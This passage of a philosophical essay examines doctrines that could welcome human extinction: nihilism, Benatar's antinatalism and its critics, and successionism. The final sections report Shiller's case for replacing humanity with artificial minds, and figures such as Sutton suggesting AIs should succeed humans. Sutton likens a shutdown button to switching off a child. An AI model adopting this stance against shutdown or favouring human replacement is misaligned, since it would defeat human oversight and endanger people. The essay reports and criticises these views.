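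Under this answer, the theory doesn't guarantee that humanity will survive, because human survival could be one of the requirements that stronger ones overrule. Otherwise, a reader who thinks goodness created the world might expect it to look after us and neglect the danger of extinction, as some religious believers do. Leslie was evidently aware of the problem, since the notes to *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* list his 1971 paper "Morality in a World Guaranteed Best Possible".

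His case for human survival doesn't need the claim that goodness can create things. Someone could reject that claim as fantasy and still agree that an Earth without life would be a sad loss. He does rely on objective value when he replies to people who think an empty world can't be bad, and when he objects to a generation that freely stops caring. But objective value isn't enough to support his case, because someone could hold a person-affecting view as an objective truth.

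Leslie also admits that objectivists can't prove their judgements to those who disagree. He thinks the nature of pain makes it evil, but also that neither logic nor experience could refute someone who thought pain had great intrinsic value. Presumably they couldn't refute someone who thought human life had no intrinsic value either.

### Hare and the student who thought nothing mattered

Hare's essay "Nothing Matters", which Hauskeller (2017) dates to 1957, bears on the fear that people who stop believing in objective value will stop caring. A Swiss student of about 18 was staying with the Hares in Oxford when he read Albert Camus's novel *L'Étranger* and became convinced that nothing mattered. Hare asked him what the word "matters" was for, and they agreed that people use it to express concern, which is always somebody's. The student's claim that nothing mattered therefore had to express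 someone's lack of concern, but it could hardly be his own, because he admitted he was concerned about many things. According to Hare, this ended the crisis.

Westphal (2020) explains the point with Hare's comparison of "My wife matters" and "My wife chatters". Chattering is something a person does, and an observer could notice that she had stopped. Mattering isn't an activity of that kind, so the student was wrong to think he had observed that nothing in the world mattered.

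Kahane replies in *If Nothing Matters* that Hare's cure is sound only if Hare was right about what "matters" means. Parfit thought Hare was wrong, and that he should have reminded the student that some things, such as suffering, matter whether or not anyone cares about them. Following the Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie, Kahane adds that Parfit may be right that the word refers to objective value, while Hare is right that no such value exists. In that case, the student was correct that nothing matters. The table shows what each position implies about extinction.

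| Position | What "it matters" means | Is anything objectively valuable? | Does extinction matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | Somebody is concerned about it | No | Yes, if people care about it |
| Parfit | It is objectively worth caring about | Yes | Yes, if it is objectively bad |
| Nihilist | It is objectively worth caring about | No | No |

Like Hare, relativists, emotivists and prescriptivists think that things matter, and they disagree with Leslie only about what makes this so. Nihilism best fits Leslie's worry. A student could become a nihilist by accepting Hare's view that there are no objective values while still assuming that only objective values count. That student would conclude that nothing is worth saving.

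### What nihilism would do to people

Nihilism doesn't give anyone a reason to despair or to kill. As Kahane argues, if nothing is good or bad, it can't be bad that nothing matters. He quotes Thomas Hardy's Tess: "If all were only vanity, who would mind it?" A nihilist who set out to destroy humanity would be acting on some other belief, or on none.

Mackie wrote that the absence of objective values is no good reason to abandon what we care about. But Kahane points out that if there are no reasons at all, as nihilism implies, there is also no good reason to keep caring. Some philosophers suggest that people could go on using moral language because it is useful, but a thoroughgoing nihilist can't call anything useful in the sense this proposal requires. Still, it is logically possible to believe that nothing matters and have exactly the same concerns as before.

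Kahane doubts that this would happen. Someone who comes to believe that witches have never existed stops believing that a neighbour is a witch. Similarly, someone who comes to believe that nothing matters will stop believing that suffering or the survival of humanity matters. People usually become indifferent to things they decide are worthless, so their concerns would probably fade along with their beliefs. Mackie, who thought we could carry on much as before, conceded that losing belief in objective values might weaken people's sense of purpose, at least for a time. Kahane concludes that we should fear belief in nihilism rather than nihilism itself, and that we therefore have a reason to avoid believing it.

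This is the best available version of Leslie's fourth step, but it rests on general assumptions about how beliefs and concerns are connected. Before adopting a value-free view of the world as an exercise, the philosopher Catherine Wilson remarks that she can't seem to help judging people and that she constantly judges her food and drink. Kahane mentions people with rare neurological disorders who believe that nothing matters, but an illness may affect motivation in ways that a philosophical argument does not. Psychologists have begun testing in experiments whether belief in relativism changes behaviour.

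Some concerns are also likely to survive nihilism better than others. Fear of pain and affection for one's children don't seem to depend on any theory of value, since other animals have something like them. A nihilist would probably still run from a fire and want someone to deflect an asteroid due next year. Concern for people who might live in a thousand years is more likely to depend on the belief that their lives would be worth something. If nihilism weakened people's concerns, it would therefore tend to make them neglect dangers in the distant future, and would be unlikely to lead anyone to spend years building a weapon.

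### Objectivists who welcome extinction

Belief in objective value does not protect people from the other doctrines on Leslie's list. A follower of Schopenhauer can say it is a fact that the world's non-existence would be better. If Leslie persuaded pessimists that value is objective, they could state their pessimism more confidently.

An objectivist who was certain that humanity ought to end might also be more dangerous than a relativist with the same wish, because he could regard everyone who disagreed as mistaken and feel entitled to overrule them. But a less certain objectivist has a strong reason to wait, since he may be wrong about what ought to happen and couldn't undo the mistake. An emotivist who hated humanity could be wrong about the consequences of killing everyone, but he wouldn't think that his hatred could be false. How much this difference matters depends on how willing people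 are to doubt themselves, and objectivists vary in that as much as anyone.

Denying objective value also makes little difference to most practical arguments about survival. A critic who reviewed books by Mackie and the American philosopher Gilbert Harman in The New York Review of Books argued that finding out whether values are part of reality would make no moral problem easier or harder to solve. Two ministers arguing about whether to pay for asteroid defences would still discuss the cost, the probability of an impact and the number of deaths.

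*Existential risk as common cause* explains why people with very different values might all want to prevent extinction, and lists some who might not, including absolute negative utilitarians, antinatalists, and people who think that humanity does more harm than good. All of them would accept or welcome extinction because of what they value. A relativist, an emotivist or a prescriptivist can value anything, including human survival, so these theories aren't dangerous in the way that pessimism and negative utilitarianism are. There is more reason to count nihilism as dangerous, because it might lead people to neglect human survival, but only if Kahane is right about how people would respond to it.

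## Antinatalism since 2006

Ten years after Leslie's book, the South African philosopher Benatar (2006) argued in *Better Never to Have Been* that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that it is always wrong to have children, that it is wrong not to abort a fetus in the earlier stages of pregnancy, and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out as a result.

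Antinatalist sentiment is ancient. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, cite the Greek story of Silenus, who told King Midas that the best thing for anyone is not to be born. Silenus was complaining that life is full of woe, whereas Benatar meant his central argument, first published in 1997, to apply to happy lives too.

### Comparing existence with never existing

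Benatar compares a situation in which some person, X, exists with one in which X never does.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good, even though nobody enjoys that good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it |

Benatar argues that never existing is better as far as pain is concerned. The pleasure in a life is good for the person who lives it, but it is no advantage over never existing, because there would be no one to miss it. Only never existing has an advantage, so coming into existence is a harm. On his argument, the amounts of pain and pleasure make no difference. Even if a child would have eighty happy years and one toothache, it would be better for that child never to exist. The only exception is a life without any pain, and Benatar thinks we should be indifferent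 between such a life and never existing.

Benatar illustrates the point about pleasure with Sick, who often falls ill but always recovers quickly, and Healthy, who never falls ill but can't recover quickly. The ability to recover quickly is good for Sick, but it doesn't make him better off than Healthy.

In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a reply to critics from 2012, Benatar argues that the table is the best explanation of four judgements that most people already accept:

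- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for the sake of the benefits the child will enjoy, but not strange to decide against having one because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had it, but nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that they didn't.
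- We are rightly sad about people suffering in distant places, but need not mourn the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited islands.

The judgement about duties is called the procreation asymmetry. Narveson, who also defended it, thought an empty universe would be no worse than a populated one. Benatar counts the interests of people who never exist when considering pain but not when considering pleasure, and so concludes that an empty universe would be better.

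Benatar's argument does not depend on the other doctrines that Leslie feared. Unlike absolute negative utilitarians, Benatar accepts that pleasure is good for people who exist. He isn't a relativist either, since he regards the asymmetry between pain and pleasure as a fundamental moral truth. His comparison of existing with never existing doesn't require pessimism, because it would apply even to people whose only suffering was an occasional headache.

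### How bad lives are

Benatar makes a separate, pessimistic argument about the quality of human lives. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, quotes him as admitting that the asymmetry alone is "insufficient to yield the anti-natalist conclusion". If being born harmed people only as much as a toothache does, for example, a couple's strong wish for a child might justify having one.

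Benatar argues that even the best lives are very bad. He lists hunger, thirst, tiredness, itches, headaches, frustration, grief and anxiety, many of which people feel daily. He says the most intense pleasures are short but the worst pains can last, and that there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure. He thinks lives go badly whether we measure them by pleasure, by satisfied desires or by a list of objective goods.

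Most people disagree with Benatar about how good their lives are. Mogensen cites surveys in which 83.6 per cent of respondents worldwide said they were very happy or quite happy. About 32 per cent chose "very happy", and in Mexico 67 per cent did. Benatar replies that three psychological tendencies distort such answers: people lean towards optimism, lower their expectations when things go badly, and judge their lives by comparison with other people's.

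These tendencies may well exist, but they don't show how much people overrate their lives. If a thermometer reads too high, the true temperature is lower than it shows, but not necessarily below freezing. Benatar would need evidence that people overrate their lives by enough to make a bad life seem good. Adaptation is also not simply an error, since someone who goes blind and comes to enjoy life again is right about enjoying it. Benatar concedes part of this, since he accepts that overrating one's life can make it better.

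Benatar can still say that how people feel isn't the right standard. Klampfer (2024) notes in *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths* that Benatar adds in a later book, *The Human Predicament* (2017), that our lives have no cosmic meaning. But it is unclear why this should make a life bad for the person living it, such as a happy nurse.

### Whether absent pleasure is bad

Many critics think the table treats absent pain and absent pleasure inconsistently. If the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to enjoy it, the absence of pleasure should be bad even when nobody exists to miss it. Or if absent pleasure is neutral because nobody exists, absent pain should be neutral too.

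The philosopher David Boonin imagines a Lucky Child who would have a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. If both absences are neutral, existing scores 999,900 and never existing scores 0. Even if absent pain counts as +100 and absent pleasure as 0, existing scores 999,800 more. Benatar rejects this calculation because he denies that the child's pleasure is an advantage over its absence. When he calls the absence of pleasure "not bad", he means "no worse than the pleasure would have been", even when the pleasure amounts to a million units. Readers who accept that nobody misses pleasures they never had may not accept this much stronger claim.

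Benatar defends his view by arguing that critics can't explain the four judgements as well as he can. Rivka Weinberg, who is otherwise sympathetic to him, explains the judgement about duties much as Narveson did, by saying that we have duties only to people who do or will exist. Benatar replies that she considers only what happens when people break each duty. A couple who fulfilled a duty to create a happy child would benefit somebody, while a couple who fulfilled their duty not to create a miserable one would benefit nobody. He says Weinberg's principle doesn't explain why only the broken duties should count.

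That is a good reply to both Narveson and Weinberg. But the same question applies to Benatar's table, which counts a possible person's pain and ignores their pleasure. He answers that the table explains what people already believe. His argument is then only as strong as those beliefs, and some people don't hold them. David Spurrett pointed out that people do talk of having a child for the child's sake. Benatar dismisses such people as "unschooled in these matters", which is awkward for his argument because his evidence is that the judgements are widely accepted.

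Skott Brill objected to the example of Sick and Healthy because quick recovery is good only as a means, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar distinguishes two meanings of "good in itself". Calling pleasure good in itself may mean that it is good if existing beings have pleasure, or that it is good if beings exist to have it. He imagines "shmersons", who would get enormous pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears, and asks whether the world is worse for lacking them, as defenders of the total view have to say it is.

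Jeff McMahan (2024) proposes a weaker asymmetry in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*. He argues that there is a reason to create people who would be well off, but that it is weaker than the reason not to create people who would be equally badly off. Suppose it is half as strong, and a couple's child has a 95 per cent chance of a life worth +50 and a 5 per cent chance of one worth −50. The reason to have the child then has a strength of 0.95 × 50 × 0.5 = 23.75, and the reason not to has a strength of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. On this view, it is permissible for most couples to have children.

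McMahan is replying to Christopher Belshaw, an antinatalist who thinks that pleasures give us reasons to act only if someone already desires them. One of his examples is also a problem for Benatar. A woman has a condition that would give any child she conceived now almost no sense of smell. If she took a medicine for six weeks, she would conceive a different child, who would enjoy food more. Most people think she should wait. But the first child could never have had a normal sense of smell, so nobody is deprived of anything if she conceives now. If absent pleasures matter only when they deprive someone, she seems to have no reason to wait.

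### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, grants Benatar his table and attacks the conclusion. Benatar reasons that life has a disadvantage (the pain) and no advantage (the pleasure counts as neutral), so it must be worse overall. He assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing always adds up to a bad thing. Mogensen shows that Benatar has good reason to reject this assumption, using lives that last for two periods:

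| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Never existing | none | none |
| Mild life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

The mild life contains no pain, so by Benatar's account it is no worse than never existing. The mixed life seems better than the mild one, because a gain of 4 outweighs a loss of 2. If never existing were better than the mixed life, it would also be better than the mild life, which Benatar denies. So never existing isn't better than the mixed life, even though the mixed life contains pain.

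To answer this objection, Benatar could deny that greater happiness at one time ever makes suffering at another worthwhile, but then nobody would have reason to undergo a painful operation for a happier old age. He could also stop being indifferent to a painless life, but he would then have to call it either better than never existing, which would mean admitting that pleasure is an advantage, or worse, which would require explaining what is wrong with it. Brown, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, had also derived dubious verdicts from Benatar's indifference to painless lives. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, likewise accepts the asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better.

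Mogensen applies the same reasoning to the survival of humanity. Nils Holtug had argued, much as in McMahan's case of the distant planet, that the procreation asymmetry favours extinction because only the miserable future lives would count. Mogensen compares three outcomes:

| | Living person | Possible person A | Possible person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5 | none | none |
| Modest survival | 5 | 1 | 1 |
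| Mixed survival | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Modest survival adds only lives worth living, so the procreation asymmetry implies that extinction is not better than modest survival. Mixed survival is plausibly better than modest survival, since B gains 4 and A loses 2. Extinction therefore isn't better than mixed survival either, even though mixed survival includes a miserable life. Accepting the asymmetry thus doesn't require welcoming extinction.

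Broome's objection still applies, so they may not be able to call extinction worse either. The argument also assumes that B's gain can make up for A's misery. Someone who thinks, like Schopenhauer, that one person's happiness never compensates for another's suffering can reject that assumption and still prefer extinction.

Mogensen's reply also does not affect Benatar's claim that lives are very bad. A life worth 2 in the first period and −5 in the second is worse than the mild life, so comparing the two does not help defend creating it. If Mogensen is right, the case for antinatalism rests mostly on pessimism, which Benatar's table was supposed to make unnecessary.

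### Starting a life and ending one

Pro-mortalism is the view that it is better for people who are already alive to die. Benatar rejects it because he distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. He holds that absent pleasure is not bad unless someone is deprived of it. Nobody is deprived when a person never exists, but a person who dies loses whatever good the rest of their life would have contained. He also counts the annihilation of the person as a further evil of death. People who exist usually want to go on living, whereas someone who never exists has no desire to be born.

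This distinction answers the common taunt that an antinatalist ought to want to die, but it is harder to maintain alongside the claim that lives are very bad. Leak grants that death deprives people of good things, but points out that how much they lose depends on the balance of good and bad in the rest of their lives. Death is a loss to someone whose remaining life would be worth +100, but it spares someone whose remaining life would be worth −100 from something worse than nothing. For example, death would not be a misfortune for someone who had one good meal a week and spent the rest of the week walking on hot coals.

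Benatar answered this worry in 2022 by describing people whose lives are objectively just short of worth continuing, but become worth continuing because these people think well of their lives. In Leak's example, someone's future would be worth −20, but a cheerful outlook adds 30, making it +10. Leak replies that Benatar describes most lives as far worse than that, so only a few fortunate people in their prime could be in this position. Leak also rejects the appeal to annihilation, and concludes that Benatar's view implies that death is good for most people, if not all.

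Most people will treat this conclusion as a reason to reject Benatar's premises. Leak mentions an objection of this kind, based on Joseph Packer's case of someone who can either talk a stranger out of a fatal fall or talk a friend out of having a child, but not both. If death is better than continued living, they should talk to the friend. An ethical theory that recommends this is probably mistaken.

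Benatar could say he meant only that lives are poor but still contain more good than bad. Death would then be a loss, and pro-mortalism would not follow. But the poor quality of lives would no longer show that it is bad to start them, and he would again need the table, which Mogensen's reply has weakened. It is hard to make the argument strong enough to show that having children is wrong without also supporting pro-mortalism.

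Leak reports that Sullivan-Bissett's *Better to Return Whence We Came* also challenges the distinction, drawing on the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, who thought death was neither good nor bad for us because we don't experience it. If Epicurus was right, death deprives nobody of anything, and Benatar loses one of his reasons for thinking it bad. But many philosophers reject the Epicurean view, and Benatar can reasonably reject it too.

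McMahan describes Belshaw, an antinatalist, as arguing that death is bad only for someone who wants to go on living. Animals, fetuses and infants can't want this, so Belshaw sees a reason to end their lives before they suffer, although he says other people's interests usually override it. McMahan finds this hard to believe. He argues that an infant who feels a pain and an hour later a much greater pleasure has been compensated, whether or not it wanted the pleasure in advance.

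Benatar also has to account for the births that deaths prevent. Suppose an asteroid would kill the 8 billion people now alive, and that 10 trillion would be born if it missed. Benatar can say that the impact would be terrible for the 8 billion, but if coming into existence is always a serious harm, the impact would also prevent 10 trillion serious harms. Narveson's view gives no weight to these future people, but on Benatar's view the harms to them might outweigh the reasons to save the living. The claim that death is bad for those who die is not enough to avoid this result. He also needs a moral rule that protects living people however many births their deaths would prevent.

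### Dying out by choice

Benatar wants people to stop having children so that humanity dies out, and he accepts that the last generation would suffer. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) criticises him for treating that generation as uniform when access to the essentials of life varies enormously around the world. The hardship would presumably fall most heavily on people in poor countries.

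A gradual decline would make the last generation smaller, but it would require more births. Starting from 8 billion people, if each generation were half the size of the one before, humanity would last about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, and around 8 billion more people would be born. On Benatar's view, each of them would be seriously harmed for the sake of others. He can accept that as the lesser evil, but his preferred ending would still involve having children, which he says is always wrong.

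In a 2025 article, Sauchelli argues that if human existence is bad overall because of a form of evil it causes, we have a collective duty to end procreation, provided that ending it doesn't cause more of the same evil. Critics could reply that the suffering of the last generation means this condition is never met. It is also unclear what a collective duty requires of one couple, whose decision can't end humanity.

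Another reply, by Deniz Kose in *Philosophy Now* issue 174 (2026), is that there are good reasons to want human life to continue. Benatar could agree that living people have such reasons but still deny that those reasons justify harming someone else by bringing that person into existence.

Not all antinatalists want extinction. Häyry and Sukenick quote the activist Lawrence Anton, who thinks a movement against procreation should oppose only procreation, even though it would very probably lead to extinction. They test his distinction with the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic ethics. It permits an act with a bad side effect if the act itself is acceptable, the bad effect is neither intended nor the means to the good one, and the good is in proportion to the harm. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller that also shortens their life. But most antinatalists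 oppose having children because they think future lives will be bad, so it is hard to see why they would avoid extinction if they could.

The principle explains why antinatalists disagree about a thought experiment called the Big Red Button, which would make the world disappear. Pressing it would end humanity by destroying everyone, while refusing to have children would end it by preventing births. Someone who cares only about suffering may see little difference between the two, but someone who respects the wishes of the living will see a large one.

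Häyry and Sukenick also reject Benatar's arguments, calling the claim that all lives are bad unconvincing and the asymmetry incomprehensible. In their view, most people find meaning in having children only because their upbringing trained them to before they could form their own ideas of a good life. They argue that parents who pass this on manipulate their children and so corrupt themselves morally. This argument has the advantage of not depending on how happy the children are. But every upbringing gives children values they didn't choose, and parents could raise a child to consider childlessness a good option. The argument would then apply to a way of raising children, not to having them.

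Häyry and Sukenick also disagree with each other. Häyry thinks nobody should be forced to stop having children, but that it would be fine if everyone chose to. Sukenick is an efilist (from "life" spelled backwards), who thinks all life has negative value and that human extinction would do too little about the suffering of wild animals. The two date efilism to 2011.

They also date the founding of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement to 1991, five years before Leslie published his list. Its supporters want people to stop having children mainly so that the rest of the living world can recover. Benatar makes the same recommendation for a nearly opposite reason. He thinks it would be better if there were no conscious life at all, including the animals that the movement's supporters hope will thrive.

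Voluntary extinction would depend on persuading almost everyone. Miller (2015), in *Utopic Pessimism*, argues that antinatalists who start from pessimism are inconsistent on this point, because voluntary extinction would require humanity as a whole to act rationally for the good of others, and pessimists deny that it can. This suggests that a consistently pessimistic antinatalist should expect humanity to carry on, but it doesn't show that having children is right, since people may fail to do what they ought to do. David Pearce, who calls himself a soft antinatalist and has no children, thinks voluntary extinction is sociologically impossible.

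## The view that AI should succeed humanity

In 1996, Leslie mentioned AI researchers who thought it might be good if computers replaced everyone, because computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter than people. He answered that computers might never be conscious, however smart they became, and that without consciousness they would not have lives worth living.

Successionists think that AIs should take over from humanity as its heirs, even if humans die out. A philosopher, a winner of the Turing Award and the founder of a Silicon Valley movement have all defended something like this view.

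### Shiller's argument for artificial replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*, gives the argument in its most careful form:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way. They could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the traits that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
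3. When a modest sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we ought to make it, even if different people will then exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Our resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would do more good if we spent them on artificial beings with better lives.
5. Therefore, once we can design such beings, we should engineer the extinction of humanity and devote the resources to them.

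Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and gives only brief reasons for them. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, so he thinks human lives fall well short of the best possible. He refers readers to Benatar for a longer argument, but he doesn't need Benatar's conclusion, because he would want to replace a human life worth 50 with an artificial life worth 90 even though the human life is well worth having.

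He defends the third premise with an example about climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for our own profit. But large policies affect which people are born, so the people who suffer from the warming would not have existed if we had chosen differently. He concludes that we have a reason not to make the future worse even when no particular person ends up worse off.

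Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept a reason to make the future better. We usually distinguish between harming someone and failing to help them. But if each policy produces different people, our choice of policy can't harm or help any of them. We can only choose between a happier population and a less happy one. He adds that most large policies will do both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we could permit almost none of them.

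An opponent could reply that we have a duty not to leave the future worse than it would otherwise have been, but no duty to improve on that. Shiller responds in a footnote that when the future depends entirely on our choice, there may be no good way to say what would otherwise have happened. In this case there seems to be one, because people have always had children and will go on having them unless someone persuades them to stop.

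The fourth premise makes the argument much stronger. Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion humans with a well-being of 8 each or 100 billion artificial beings with 10 each. Replacing the humans would raise the total well-being in each generation from 80 billion to 1,000 billion. Even if the last humans each lost half their well-being by giving up children, their total loss would be only 40 billion, and the gain would recur in every later generation.

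Shiller also borrows the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents choosing among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu was writing about medical choices in human reproduction, but Shiller extends the principle to artificial offspring because he thinks it makes no moral difference whether a child is made of silicon.

Shiller uses the word "extinction" but rules out force and suicide. He imagines one generation choosing artificial offspring instead of human ones, or each human generation being much smaller than the last. The last humans would also have their artificial progeny for company, which partly addresses the worry about hardship raised by Benatar's plan for ending humanity. Shiller calls replacing ourselves "the good and decent thing" but doesn't claim it is a duty, and he allows that people may have a right to natural children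 if they want them.

He then replies to three objections. The first is that our imperfections make our lives deeper. He answers that designers could give artificial beings whichever imperfections are good for them, including mortality and an unhappy love life, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us the ideal mix by luck.

The second objection is that we could use medicine and genetics to perfect humans instead. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that weren't designed to be repaired. Even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland, while artificial beings might need much less.

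The last objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world. Shiller answers that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that people who value the species could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities. This is a large concession, because his argument would then support a much smaller human population rather than the extinction he set out to defend.

In another footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, which would also end the suffering of wild animals. Anyone who accepts his argument about humans will find this hard to reject, since a hunted rabbit's life is probably further from ideal than ours. Many readers will conclude that one of the premises is false. Shiller expects this and says sceptics should choose which to reject. They could deny that we can make artificial minds or know that we have made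 them, deny that anything could replace what is valuable in us, or deny that we owe much to future generations.

### How Leslie's premise supports replacement

One possible reason Shiller lists for caring about future generations is that we should produce as many people as possible at the highest levels of well-being. For this he cites, among others, Leslie, who published "The Need to Generate Happy People" in 1989.

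Leslie wanted philosophers to accept that merely possible people matter, because he thought they would then see that human extinction would be a tragedy. But the artificial beings Shiller describes are merely possible too. If they would be happier and more numerous than our descendants, someone who counts all possible lives equally should prefer them. Leslie could resist this conclusion only by doubting that the artificial beings would be conscious, or by giving humans some special importance.

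Successionists and pessimists therefore reach the conclusion that Leslie feared from nearly opposite starting points. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* explains that philosophical pessimists want no more creatures like us in the future, while successionists want a new kind of being to take our place. A successionist can think that life is wonderful and that there should be far more of it.

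The table compares how several moral views judge an empty world and a world of happy machines, assuming the machines are conscious and leaving aside any harm to people now alive.

| View | Humanity ends and nothing replaces it | Happier machines replace humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | An enormous loss | A gain |
| Narveson's person-affecting view | No loss | No loss and no gain |
| Absolute negative utilitarianism | A gain, if it ends suffering | Depends on how much the machines suffer |
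| Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake | A loss | Still a loss |

Narveson's view, which Leslie considered dangerous, provides no reason to create happy machines, and therefore no reason to replace humanity with them. The total view provides the strongest reasons to protect humanity from asteroids and nuclear war, but the weakest reasons to prevent happier beings from replacing it.

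However, Shiller's argument doesn't depend on the total view. Someone may think that there is no reason to create happy people but that, if we are going to create somebody, we should create whoever will be happiest. That is why most people think the woman in Belshaw's example should take the medicine before she conceives. If there will be a next generation in any case, the same reasoning favours an artificial one.

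Hedonistic utilitarians, such as the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, need fewer premises. They think that only happiness and suffering matter, whoever feels them, so humans should step aside for better beings if that would produce more happiness. Because this theory counts the losses of the living as only one part of the total, it lacks Shiller's safeguards against force. Knutsson used the same feature to argue that classical utilitarians may have to kill and replace everyone.

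### What successionists have said

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wanted participants to consider what would make an AI a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that advise on American AI policy.

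Faggella told an audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) writes that Faggella believes humans are morally obliged to create a superior species and then make way for it. Shapiro once believed something similar but now disagrees.

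Leslie's objection applies directly to Faggella. If the AIs were not conscious, letting them replace humanity would end what Faggella wants them to carry on. But the two men's views of value overlap. Faggella asked his audience to put "cosmic questions" ahead of moral aspirations tied to human chromosomes, and Leslie also thought that value doesn't depend on what humans happen to care about.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in 2025, puts less emphasis on happiness. In an interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that "biological extinction" was not the point, because our understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

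Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts Sutton's later interview with David A. Price for the *Wall Street Journal*. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

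Parents shouldn't have such a button, but they may defend themselves if a grown child tries to kill them, and doing so doesn't imply that they think their DNA is sacred. The comparison may be a reason to treat conscious AIs well, but it isn't a reason to accept being killed by them. Shiller could not accept that either, because he wants humans to choose their own ending.

Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Price calls people who hold this view "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline is wrong about secrecy in Sutton's case, since he gave journalists his opinions under his own name.

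The British philosopher Nick Land holds a darker version of this view. Vincent Lê's *The no-human future* (2026), an Aeon essay, explains that Land's philosophy, accelerationism, attacks the belief that reality revolves around human beings. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes the essay as saying that Land thinks capitalism serves to bring about "the human species' extinction" and create an artificial superintelligence. Land's case, as Lê presents it, doesn't rest on the machines being happy, so Leslie's doubt about their consciousness doesn't count against it. But Land has no obvious reason to welcome them either. We all die, and our values may not outlive us, but it doesn't follow that anything ought to take our place.

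Land's ideas have spread in a simplified form. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022. Vox reports that he calls it a "meta-religion" about faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and says that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if the universe has such a tendency, people could reasonably oppose it, just as doctors oppose the tendency of bodies to wear out. Shapiro makes the more modest point that nothing in science or engineering requires humans to remain superior to machines forever. He is probably right, but surpassing people would not by itself entitle machines to replace them.

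### Elon Musk's bootloader posts

Elon Musk has repeatedly called humanity a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. In an April 2024 post, he called humans "the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" and suggested that we might also serve as a backup plan for intelligence (LifeSiteNews, *Elon Musk says Neuralink brain implants will 'augment human capabilities dramatically'*). A year later he wrote that it "increasingly appears" that humanity is such a bootloader (*Мъск*, in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud).

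In these posts, Musk could be predicting an outcome without wanting it. He also argued the other side in 2015, when the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of "speciesism" for objecting to digital minds taking over. But on 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", and calling an outcome a success is more than predicting it. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI read it similarly.

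Musk has also condemned people who want humanity to disappear. According to *Тайное общество*, a report in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, he criticised an "extinctionist mindset" in an interview, describing people who think that none of the Earth's eight billion inhabitants should have existed. A successionist could reject that view too, since humans had to exist to create AI. But Musk also said that a universe with humanity is more interesting than one without it. That fits less well with the idea that humans are only a first stage, so his overall position is unclear.

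### Merging with machines

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the same metaphor in 2017 for something he hoped to avoid. In a blog post called "The Merge", he guessed that humans could either start up digital intelligence, as a bootloader does, and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or find a way to merge with the machines successfully. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes his reasoning that two species will have conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better for humans and AIs to be on one team.

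Sam Altman was vague about what merging with AI involves. He said it might mean plugging electrodes into our brains or just becoming close friends with a chatbot. He had told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that in "the full-on-crazy version" people would upload their brains into the cloud, and that he would love that.

On 1 May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with his earlier statements and argues that uploaded people would be so different from us that they would count as a new species.

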